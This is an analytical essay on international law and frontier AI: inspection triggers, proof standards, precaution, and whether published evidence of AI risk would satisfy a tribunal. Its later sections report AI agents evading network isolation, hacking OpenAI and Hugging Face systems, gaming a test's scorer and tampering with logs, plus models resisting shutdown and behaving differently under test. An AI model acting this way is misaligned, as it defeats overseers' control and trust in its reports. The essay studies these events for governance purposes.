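The Moscow Mechanism belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body. A member state that sees a particularly serious threat to human rights in another member can start an expert mission with the support of nine others. In 2018, 16 states used it to examine abuses in Chechnya. Russia refused to cooperate, and the expert wrote his report without visiting. The states could start the mission without Russia's agreement, but they could not make Russia admit the expert. A report written without access would be less useful for AI, because most of the evidence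 is inside the developer's systems.

The voting rule can matter as much as the trigger. Any party to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, could request an inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. A state with few allies could therefore start an inspection under the chemical rule that would often be blocked under the nuclear one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make inspection harder still, since its consensus rule gives each council member a veto.

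Governments also hesitate to accuse each other even when they have the right to. A secretariat can raise the same concern without starting a dispute between two countries, and it can combine reports from several sources. A scientific panel is better suited to identifying a new kind of danger than to investigating one developer, because it usually depends on published work or on data that companies choose to share. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produces assessments but cannot start an inspection.

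A developer's employees are often the only people outside management who know about a bad test result before an accident. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, on access to environmental information and justice, lets members of the public complain directly to its compliance committee, and they have brought most of the committee's cases. An AI treaty could similarly let employees send evidence to the secretariat. Some employees would be mistaken or have a grudge, and a rival government might pose as an employee, so the secretariat would have to check a report before acting on it. The treaty would also have to protect employees from dismissal and prosecution under their own country's law, because few would otherwise come forward.

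A sensible design would probably combine several triggers. An abusive request for information does the host little harm, so any party or whistleblower could start one through the secretariat. An inspection could expose a developer's secrets and delay a training run by weeks, and a rival might want one for those reasons. The treaty could therefore require a request from the secretariat or from a small group of parties that are not all allies, and the inspection would go ahead unless a large majority objected. A party that wanted an inspection for its own advantage would then have to persuade someone who would not share that advantage.

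### State B with a treaty and without one

Suppose A and B are parties to an AI treaty that requires them to disclose dangerous test results and lets any party question another through the secretariat. B gives the leaked report to the secretariat, which asks A for the full results, much as the World Health Organization verifies outbreak reports. If A provides them, the matter can end there.

If A refuses, B can invoke A's responsibility. The duty to disclose protects a collective interest, so B has standing under Article 48 even though it has no AI industry and has suffered no loss. B should send A written notice of its claim, which Article 43 requires and which also establishes a dispute. To go to court, B needs a clause in the treaty that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction.

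With such a clause, B could ask the Court for urgent measures while the case continued. B would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to its rights. The Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence, and a similar order could require A to keep the developer's test records and copies of the model. The Myanmar order took about ten weeks, which is fast for a court, but a developer could release a model in much less time.

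Without an AI treaty, B could still ask A for an explanation, and customary law might require A to notify any state likely to be affected by its developer's work. Shared exposure helps B most in this case because, if the report is sound, the pathogen could reach any country, so A could not easily exclude B for being far away. But B would have no secretariat to press A for an answer.

B could invoke A's responsibility if A had breached a duty to assess the risk or notify B. If an outbreak reached B's population, B would also be an injured state and could claim compensation. Either way, B could sue only if A had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The inter-state complaints procedure of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires consent. It applies only between states that have both accepted it, as the United States has, and leads at most to conciliation. No state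 is known to have used it.

B's remaining option is an advisory opinion, which requires neither A's consent nor a dispute. Small island states started the campaign that led to the climate opinion, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*. B could similarly try to persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the Court what duties states owe each other over advanced AI. The opinion could not force A to release the test results, but it could settle whether A has a duty to notify and to whom A owes it. The Court took almost 28 months to answer the Assembly's climate request.

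## Proof and precaution: how much certainty international law requires

A state with standing still has to prove the facts. In the hypothetical case, state B has only a leaked test report, while the developer in state A has the model, the full results and the staff who ran the tests. Rules of proof determine which side must prove a disputed fact and how certain a court must be. The precautionary principle concerns dangers that science cannot yet confirm. Under the usual form of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

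### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof normally falls on the side that asserts a fact. The standard of proof, meaning how certain the court must be, rises with the gravity of the accusation.

Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide in the war of the 1990s. According to the *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that "charges of exceptional gravity" require evidence that is "fully conclusive". The Court found overwhelming evidence of mass killings in many parts of Bosnia, but proof of genocidal intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. It did not find that Serbia had committed or directed the massacre.

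Bosnia also claimed that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide. The Court required proof of this claim at "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", and Bosnia succeeded. The Court could not find that Serbia's leaders had been certain genocide was coming, but it found that they "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk". Bosnia therefore had to prove with a high level of certainty that the leaders knew of the risk, but did not have to prove they knew genocide would happen.

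The same distinction would help state B. To show that A neglected a duty of prevention, B would need strong evidence that A knew, or should have known, of a serious risk from the model, but B would not need to show that the model would probably cause an outbreak. Judges Shi and Koroma, in a joint declaration on the genocide case, added that a claimant must identify "a clear missed moment of opportunity to act". The day B gave A the leaked report could be such a moment.

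### When the other state controls the evidence

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain first tried to prove that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A naval officer testified that he had seen two Yugoslav minesweepers load mines and leave port a few days before the explosions. The ICJ did not think this proved where the ships had laid the mines, and it treated what others had told the officer as mere allegation.

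Britain's other argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The ICJ reasoned as follows:

1. A state may have to explain an unlawful act that occurs on its territory. It cannot simply plead ignorance, and may to some extent have to describe the inquiries it has made.
2. Control over territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of the act, and does not shift the burden of proof.
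3. Because that control often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence.
4. The inferences must still leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

Albania had watched the channel closely and fired towards British cruisers that May. After the explosions it neither investigated nor protested against the minelaying. Naval experts sent to the coast by the Court estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours there and passed within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night, observers at one of the lookout posts could see and hear a blacked-out ship. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

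*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, concluded that the freer use of inference effectively shifted the burden of proof. That seems slightly too strong, because Britain still had to supply a chain of facts that pointed to only one conclusion. But Albania's failure to investigate became part of that chain, so a government that received a specific warning about an AI model and did nothing would risk having its inaction used as evidence against it.

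B would find the rest of the *Corfu Channel* reasoning harder to use. Britain reasoned from two damaged ships and a minefield, whereas B cannot point to an outbreak, an escaped model or any other unlawful act for A to explain.

Courts have also been lenient with states that withhold evidence. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia refused to produce unedited copies of certain documents. The Court rejected Bosnia's requests for them, partly because Bosnia had so much other evidence, and merely noted the suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. An AI treaty could improve on this by specifying the consequences of a refusal. For example, if a state withheld test results without a good reason, the treaty's secretariat could treat the suspicion as strong enough to justify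 an evaluation.

### Admissions, leaks and experts

The ICJ gives particular weight to statements that harm the interests of the state whose representative makes them. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that such statements by senior officials can be a form of admission. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it said it prefers evidence from people with direct knowledge, recorded at the time of the events. It is cautious about material that a party prepared specially for the case or that comes from a single source.

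A political gesture does not count as an admission. In 2005, Serbian television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six prisoners near Srebrenica, and the government responded with a declaration. Bosnia argued that Serbia had in doing so accepted responsibility for genocide, but the ICJ held that the declaration was political and not intended as an admission.

AI developers often warn about their own products. A company does not speak for its government, so its warning is not an admission by the state, but it would still be evidence from people who know the model well and have a commercial reason to play down its dangers. A finding by A's government testers would be stronger evidence, because it would also show what A knew.

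If the leaked report is genuine, people with direct knowledge wrote it before any dispute began, and the Court values both qualities. But it comes from a single source, and B cannot yet authenticate it. News coverage would not fix this weakness because, as the Court observed in *Nicaragua*, many reports of the same fact can come from one source. The leak itself would probably not make the document inadmissible. The ICJ has no general rule against improperly obtained evidence, and in *Corfu Channel* it relied on the mines that Britain had found in an unlawful sweep.

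A court would also need help to understand the tests. In their joint dissent in *Pulp Mills*, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that some scientific disputes require an "interweaving of legal process with knowledge and expertise" that only trained experts can provide. Their criticism would apply especially strongly to AI, because a test's result can depend on how the testers question the model and what tools they give it.

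### How treaties word the principle

Even good experts may be unable to say how dangerous an activity is. Four well-known texts address this uncertainty, and their wording differs enough to affect what a state may do.

| Text | What brings it into operation | Effect of uncertainty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | "Threats of serious or irreversible damage" | "Shall not be used as a reason for postponing" measures | Measures must be cost-effective; states act "according to their capabilities" |
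| UN climate convention, Article 3(3) (1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | "Should not be used as a reason for postponing such measures" | Policies should be cost-effective |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) (2000) | Potential harm from a living modified organism | "Shall not prevent" the importing party from taking a decision | Covers decisions about imports |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 (1994) | "Insufficient" scientific evidence | A member "may provisionally adopt" a measure | Must use available information, seek more and review the measure |

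Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is not a treaty, begins with an instruction to apply precaution widely, but its next sentence covers only serious or irreversible environmental damage. The UN climate convention is a treaty, but it uses "should" where Principle 15 uses "shall". Neither text specifies a measure that a state must take.

The Cartagena Protocol governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Article 10(6) does not require the possible harm to be serious or irreversible, so an importing country can refuse a shipment more easily than Principle 15 alone would suggest. The importing country can also require the exporter to carry out and pay for the risk assessment. If new scientific information appears, the exporter can request a review, and the importing country must reply within 90 days.

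The Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests and contaminated food. It normally requires governments to base these measures on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 makes an exception when there is too little evidence for an adequate assessment.

A ban on importing an AI model would fall outside all four texts. Their value for an AI treaty is as models for drafting.

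### Three versions of precaution

Advocates often treat precaution as a single rule, but it has three versions, which place increasing demands on developers.

The version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under this version, a state could not reject every proposal to regulate AI merely because scientists disagree about the danger, but it could reject a particular proposal because it cost too much or would not work.

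**Uncertainty permits action.** The Cartagena Protocol and Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement protect a government that acts before the evidence is complete. This version of the precautionary principle would help State B defend a restriction in its own market, but it does not entitle B to act inside State A's territory.

Under one version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates the risk. The World Charter for Nature, a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution from 1982, comes close to this. Under the Charter, proponents of a risky activity should demonstrate that its benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and the activity should not proceed if its potential effects are not fully understood. Many countries similarly bar companies from selling a medicine until they have produced evidence that it is safe.

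The third version would change the hypothetical case most, because the developer would have to show that its model was acceptably safe, instead of B having to show that it was dangerous. A treaty could adopt this rule, as the draft by Scher and colleagues largely does for training above its limits. International courts have given the rule little support where no treaty adopts it.

### Whether precaution is binding law

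The best authority for precaution is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It concerns states that sponsor companies to explore and mine the international seabed. The mining regulations already required these states to apply Principle 15, so a non-binding statement had become a legal duty for them.

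The Chamber also held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence, even outside the regulations. The duty applies when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregarded those indications would breach it. Because many treaties now include similar wording, the Chamber saw a "trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". Such a trend does not establish that precaution is already customary law, and a sponsoring state has accepted a special relationship with its mining company. A state that hosts AI developers also supervises them, but the ruling extends to that state only by analogy.

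The main authority for caution is *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in its river treaty with Uruguay reversed the burden of proof. The ICJ accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but held that it did not reverse the burden. The Court expected Uruguay to provide the evidence it held, but Argentina still had to prove its case. In his separate opinion, Judge Cançado Trindade found it incomprehensible that the Court had not dwelt on the precautionary principle when both parties had invoked it.

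The two rulings conflict less than their reputations suggest. The Seabed Disputes Chamber cited *Pulp Mills* in support of the trend it described, and did not claim that precaution shifts the burden of proof. A government can have a duty to take uncertain dangers seriously, and a state that accuses it of neglecting them must still prove the neglect.

WTO bodies have been more reluctant to recognize precaution as law. In its 1998 *EC–Hormones* ruling, the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, thought it unnecessary and probably imprudent to decide whether precaution had become general or customary law. A WTO panel on genetically modified crops also declined to decide the question in 2006. Even Druzin and colleagues concede that the principle's exact legal contours remain debated.

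B would be safest arguing that due diligence includes precaution. It could then argue that A ignored a plausible warning, without having to prove that precaution is a separate principle binding every state.

### Ascertainable risk and theoretical uncertainty

*EC–Hormones* is the most useful case on the minimum evidence for precaution. The European Communities, now the EU, had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained that the ban lacked a scientific basis. Because the ban was not provisional, the Europeans did not rely on Article 5.7 and had to base the ban on a risk assessment.

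The WTO Appellate Body excluded what it called theoretical uncertainty as a ground for restrictions. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, so if that kind of doubt were enough, a government could ban anything. In a later case about Australian restrictions on salmon, the Appellate Body said the risk must be "ascertainable". It does not have to reach a minimum size, and governments may consider how people will actually use a product, including the possibility that farmers will misuse hormones. They may also act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists.

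The Europeans lost because their evidence was too general. Their studies examined the cancer risk from hormones, but not specifically from residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that such meat might cause one case of breast cancer per million women. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of those residues.

By analogy, the possibility that an AI model will cause a catastrophe is a theoretical uncertainty, because nobody can rule it out for any model. If sound tests showed that a particular model helped novices with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, that would be an ascertainable risk. General research on AI or an expert's personal estimate of the chance of disaster would probably have the same weakness as the European evidence, even if the expert was right.

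Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement gives governments more freedom when studies are scarce. Prevost (2005) notes that before *Japan–Apples*, the Appellate Body had treated the provision as embodying the precautionary principle. That case concerned Japanese restrictions on American apples, intended to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. The Appellate Body explained in its ruling that Article 5.7 depends on insufficient evidence, not on scientific uncertainty alone. Researchers and growers had some 200 years of experience with fire blight, so Japan could not rely on the exception merely because some doubt remained.

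A government that adopts a provisional measure must also seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period, whose length depends partly on how hard the information is to obtain. A government that suspended an AI model under a similar clause could not maintain the suspension indefinitely without investigating. It would need access to the model or its test results, so the clause would strengthen the case for disclosure. A developer that refused to provide more evidence might lose sympathy if it complained that the existing evidence was insufficient.

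### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. A government that must avoid every action that might cause serious harm cannot permit a risky technology, but it often cannot ban the technology either, because a ban also has risks. Strict testing of medicines, for example, protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would save lives. The principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

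Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, but not to the weak version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. A halt to AI training could delay a useful treatment or, as A's officials fear, let a less careful developer in state C take the lead. The strong version would therefore seem to forbid both the training and the halt.

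The usual reply is to limit the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself proposes an "anti-catastrophe" version. When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can be reasonable to guard against the worst one if the precautions do not cost too much or create comparable dangers. Limiting the principle in this way removes many of the conflicts, because delaying most products does not risk a catastrophe. People can die when a treatment is delayed, but the delay does not threaten humanity's survival.

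The reply is weaker if both sides can plausibly predict a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to prevent the next pandemic could invoke the same principle against a halt. Limiting the principle to irreversible harm also excludes little, since a single death is irreversible. To avoid favoring whichever side makes the more vivid prediction, the limited principle therefore still needs a minimum of evidence, such as the Seabed Disputes Chamber's "plausible indications" of risk.

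Sunstein's objection is weaker against disclosure than against a halt. If A hands over test results, the developer can continue its work while others examine them. The results might reveal a military capability or help someone make a pathogen, but disclosing them also reduces the uncertainty that makes the choice difficult.

### Proof to look and proof to stop

Disclosure powers depend on this difference between examining a danger and stopping an activity. B wants the full results because it does not know whether the model is dangerous. If B had to prove the danger first, it could rarely use a disclosure power, because the proof would be in the results it was requesting.

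Several authorities require less proof for an inquiry than for a finding of responsibility or a restriction:

| Authority | Enough for an inquiry | Needed for blame or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* | An unlawful act on the state's territory | Inferences that leave no reasonable doubt |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 206 | Reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution | Not specified |
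| IAEA special inspections | Information too poor for the agency to do its work | Inability to verify that no diversion occurred, for a report to the Security Council |
| EU AI Act | A need for information to assess compliance | A serious and substantiated concern, for an order to reduce risk |

These authorities do not give states a general right to examine activities in another state. In *Corfu Channel*, the inquiry consisted of an explanation from the state that controlled the territory. Under the law of the sea, the state in charge of an activity assesses the risk itself and publishes or shares its report. The IAEA and the European Commission can examine matters from outside, but only because states agreed to the treaties and legislation that gave them those powers. Article 11 of the International Law Commission's non-binding articles on preventing cross-border harm comes closest to a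 general right, but a state that receives a request for notification could answer with documented reasons for refusing.

Precaution therefore provides only an argument for letting outsiders demand test results or enter a laboratory on suspicion of a catastrophic AI risk. It is a good argument for drafting a treaty, because states have accepted the same pattern elsewhere, but precaution does not bind a state that has not consented.

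Stopping an activity does not always require full proof either. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing. ITLOS could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it ordered the three countries to keep to their agreed catch limits while the dispute continued. About a year later, an arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. Article 5.7 similarly permits provisional measures on incomplete evidence. These examples support a brief pause that somebody must review, not a permanent halt.

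An AI treaty could set three thresholds based on this pattern. Reasonable grounds for suspicion would entitle the secretariat to information. Credible evidence of imminent and irreversible harm would justify a pause, which would expire after a fixed period unless an evaluation supported extending it. A lasting halt would require a finding, based on tests of the particular model, that the danger was serious and that lesser safeguards had failed or would not work.

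Under such a treaty, the leaked report would probably meet the first threshold if it identified the model, described the tests and included details an outsider would be unlikely to invent. B could ask for the full results without proving the report was authentic. A could reply that the report was forged, but it would have to say what inquiries it had made. A bare denial would justify further questions.

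The report would meet the second threshold only if it also indicated that harm was close, for example because the developer was about to release the model with the safeguards that had failed the tests. Otherwise A could reasonably let the training continue while outside experts repeated the tests. B could not obtain a lasting halt on the report alone, because nobody would yet have established whether the tests were sound or the developer had fixed the problem.

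## Whether the evidence on AI meets those legal standards

The published evidence on AI bears on four claims: that models have dangerous capabilities, that they act outside their instructions, that serious harm could follow, and that extinction has a particular probability. The evidence for the first two is good. The claim about serious harm is an inference from that evidence, and estimates of the probability of extinction are opinions. Justifying a total ban on advanced AI requires the inference and probably the estimates too, but justifying disclosure doesn't require the estimates.

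### Cyber capabilities

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction.

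Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found ways to compromise a well-protected browser and operating system.

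A tribunal would probably accept that the capability exists. OpenAI's statement comes from people with direct knowledge, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the capability. But the admission is not purely against OpenAI's interests, since claiming to have an exceptionally skilled model is also advertising. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" critical systems, while its announcement describes one browser and one operating system. A judge would want to see the other results before finding that Astra had met the definition.

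OpenAI had made a weaker claim on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. It based this statement on specific test results and expert assessments, so the statement would have justified a request for those results. Without that evidence, "cannot rule out" could describe any untested model, which would be the kind of theoretical uncertainty that the WTO's Appellate Body rejected in *EC–Hormones*.

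None of this measures how likely an attack is. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse is not the probability that an attacker will succeed, because criminals might do better or worse than OpenAI's testers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The British government would therefore find it hard to claim that it thought safeguards could not be bypassed. But most frontier developers are in other countries, and the institute has relied on their voluntary cooperation.

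### Biological capabilities

Anthropic, another American developer, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5.

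Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5 was also below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The CB-1 threshold is close to the expert-level help with weapons that California's SB 53 covers. However, Anthropic says it "treats" its models as having these capabilities, and a company can add protections as a precaution without establishing that they are needed. In the hypothetical case, a similar statement by state A's developer would show that it took the danger seriously enough to pay for safeguards, but would not prove that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

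Anthropic also writes the thresholds. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the CB-2 threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. If a treaty used developers' own thresholds as triggers, developers could influence when its powers applied.

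Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

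This trial does not prove that AI fails to help novices, though a developer would cite it as proof. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their likelihood of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are considerably weaker than those of late 2026.

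The trial examined the right question because it observed real people doing laboratory work. The developers' tests cover newer models but mostly use substitutes for that work. *EC–Hormones* required evidence specific to the danger at issue, and neither the trial nor the developers' findings would fully meet that requirement for a current model. They would still count as the "plausible indications" of risk that trigger a duty of precaution under the 2011 seabed opinion.

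### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that AI systems act outside their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

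Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack lasting several days that the models coordinated on a shared message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

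According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents (copies of AI models working on their own) used the board, although each was supposed to be isolated. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 agents took part in the attack.

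A tribunal could find with great confidence that the agents exceeded their instructions, because OpenAI admitted it, the victim detected the intrusion and outside investigators examined the records. It would have more trouble establishing the motive, because Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, while according to noze's account of the METR report, they were trying to understand the scoring program. The disagreement matters little legally, because a duty of prevention depends on what people should have foreseen, not on what a machine was trying to achieve.

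There is strong evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen some kind of problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI concluded that alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

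However, a company's knowledge is not its government's, and these accounts do not show that American officials knew of the warning signs. It would therefore have been difficult in July to argue that the United States had breached its duty of due diligence. That argument would be easier after a similar incident, because every government has now had the chance to read about this one.

The harm was also small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. Two other laboratories later disclosed incidents that also caused no significant damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. 80,000 Hours considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, so it had no reason to play down the damage. The main victim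 and the developer are both headquartered in the United States, so the Hugging Face incident gives little support to a claim of cross-border harm.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. That may be true, but a treaty on frontier AI would also cover internal testing, where developers sometimes reduce those safeguards on purpose. When OpenAI recreated the situation in a simulated test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

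A tribunal should be cautious about the Astra result, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. More generally, good behaviour in a test does not prove that a model will behave well elsewhere, although a successful attack does prove that it can attack.

### Scientific assessments of serious harm

To treat a small breach as evidence of catastrophic risk, a tribunal would have to infer that a more capable model could do the same thing to a more important target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, considered that inference. More than 100 experts wrote it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities that a full loss of control would require, and said that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was.

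The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report (July 2026), the panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratory tests, systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that the gap between capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

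The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September. In the panel's accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for a loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

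This evidence suits the law of precaution unusually well, because that law requires plausible grounds, not a prediction. It does little to support a claim of breach, because the step from the incident to a severe outcome is still an extrapolation. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* illustrates that gap by treating the incident as the first documented indication on a scale of warning levels that ends in a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms".

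On the day of the brief, several panel members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. Joëlle Barral, also an executive at Google DeepMind, called investing in fear "not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people treat AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where they still disagree, and a court would make the same distinction.

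The AI panel has much less legal authority than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the science later. The International Court of Justice relied on those reports in its climate opinion. The AI panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and its preliminary report does not represent the views of any government or the UN. Ressa said the panel included only findings with a broad scientific consensus, according to The National, but no member has to endorse every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

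The AI panel also depends partly on what companies publish, whereas climate scientists take their own measurements of the atmosphere and oceans. A government that disliked the findings could question the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. Such ties would not show that a finding was wrong, but a court would consider them if the evidence was otherwise balanced.

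The panel's reports put governments on notice. When the preliminary report went to all 193 UN members, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). A state can no longer plead ignorance of the general danger, but the duties in *Corfu Channel* and the genocide case arose from knowledge of a particular minefield and a particular threat of massacre. A state cannot learn from a general report that a developer on its territory has a dangerous model.

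### Estimates of the probability of extinction

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

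Public statements in September 2026 differed more widely. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, claimed that the people who build AI think it might wipe out humanity this decade, *The Straits Times* reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the chance of doomsday in 2030 at zero, according to Chen (2026) in the *Global Times*. Neither Coxon's decision to give up his industry job nor Huang's business selling chips to the industry establishes who is right.

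Even the careful surveys are weak evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment through an inability to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent, higher than when they asked about AI causing such an outcome in general. It should have been no higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording probably affected the numbers.

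Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because there are none. Even without past cases, engineers can estimate the risk of a kind of reactor accident that has never happened from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no equivalent rates for the steps that would lead to extinction. Their record of forecasting easier questions is also mixed. The UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than many experts had predicted.

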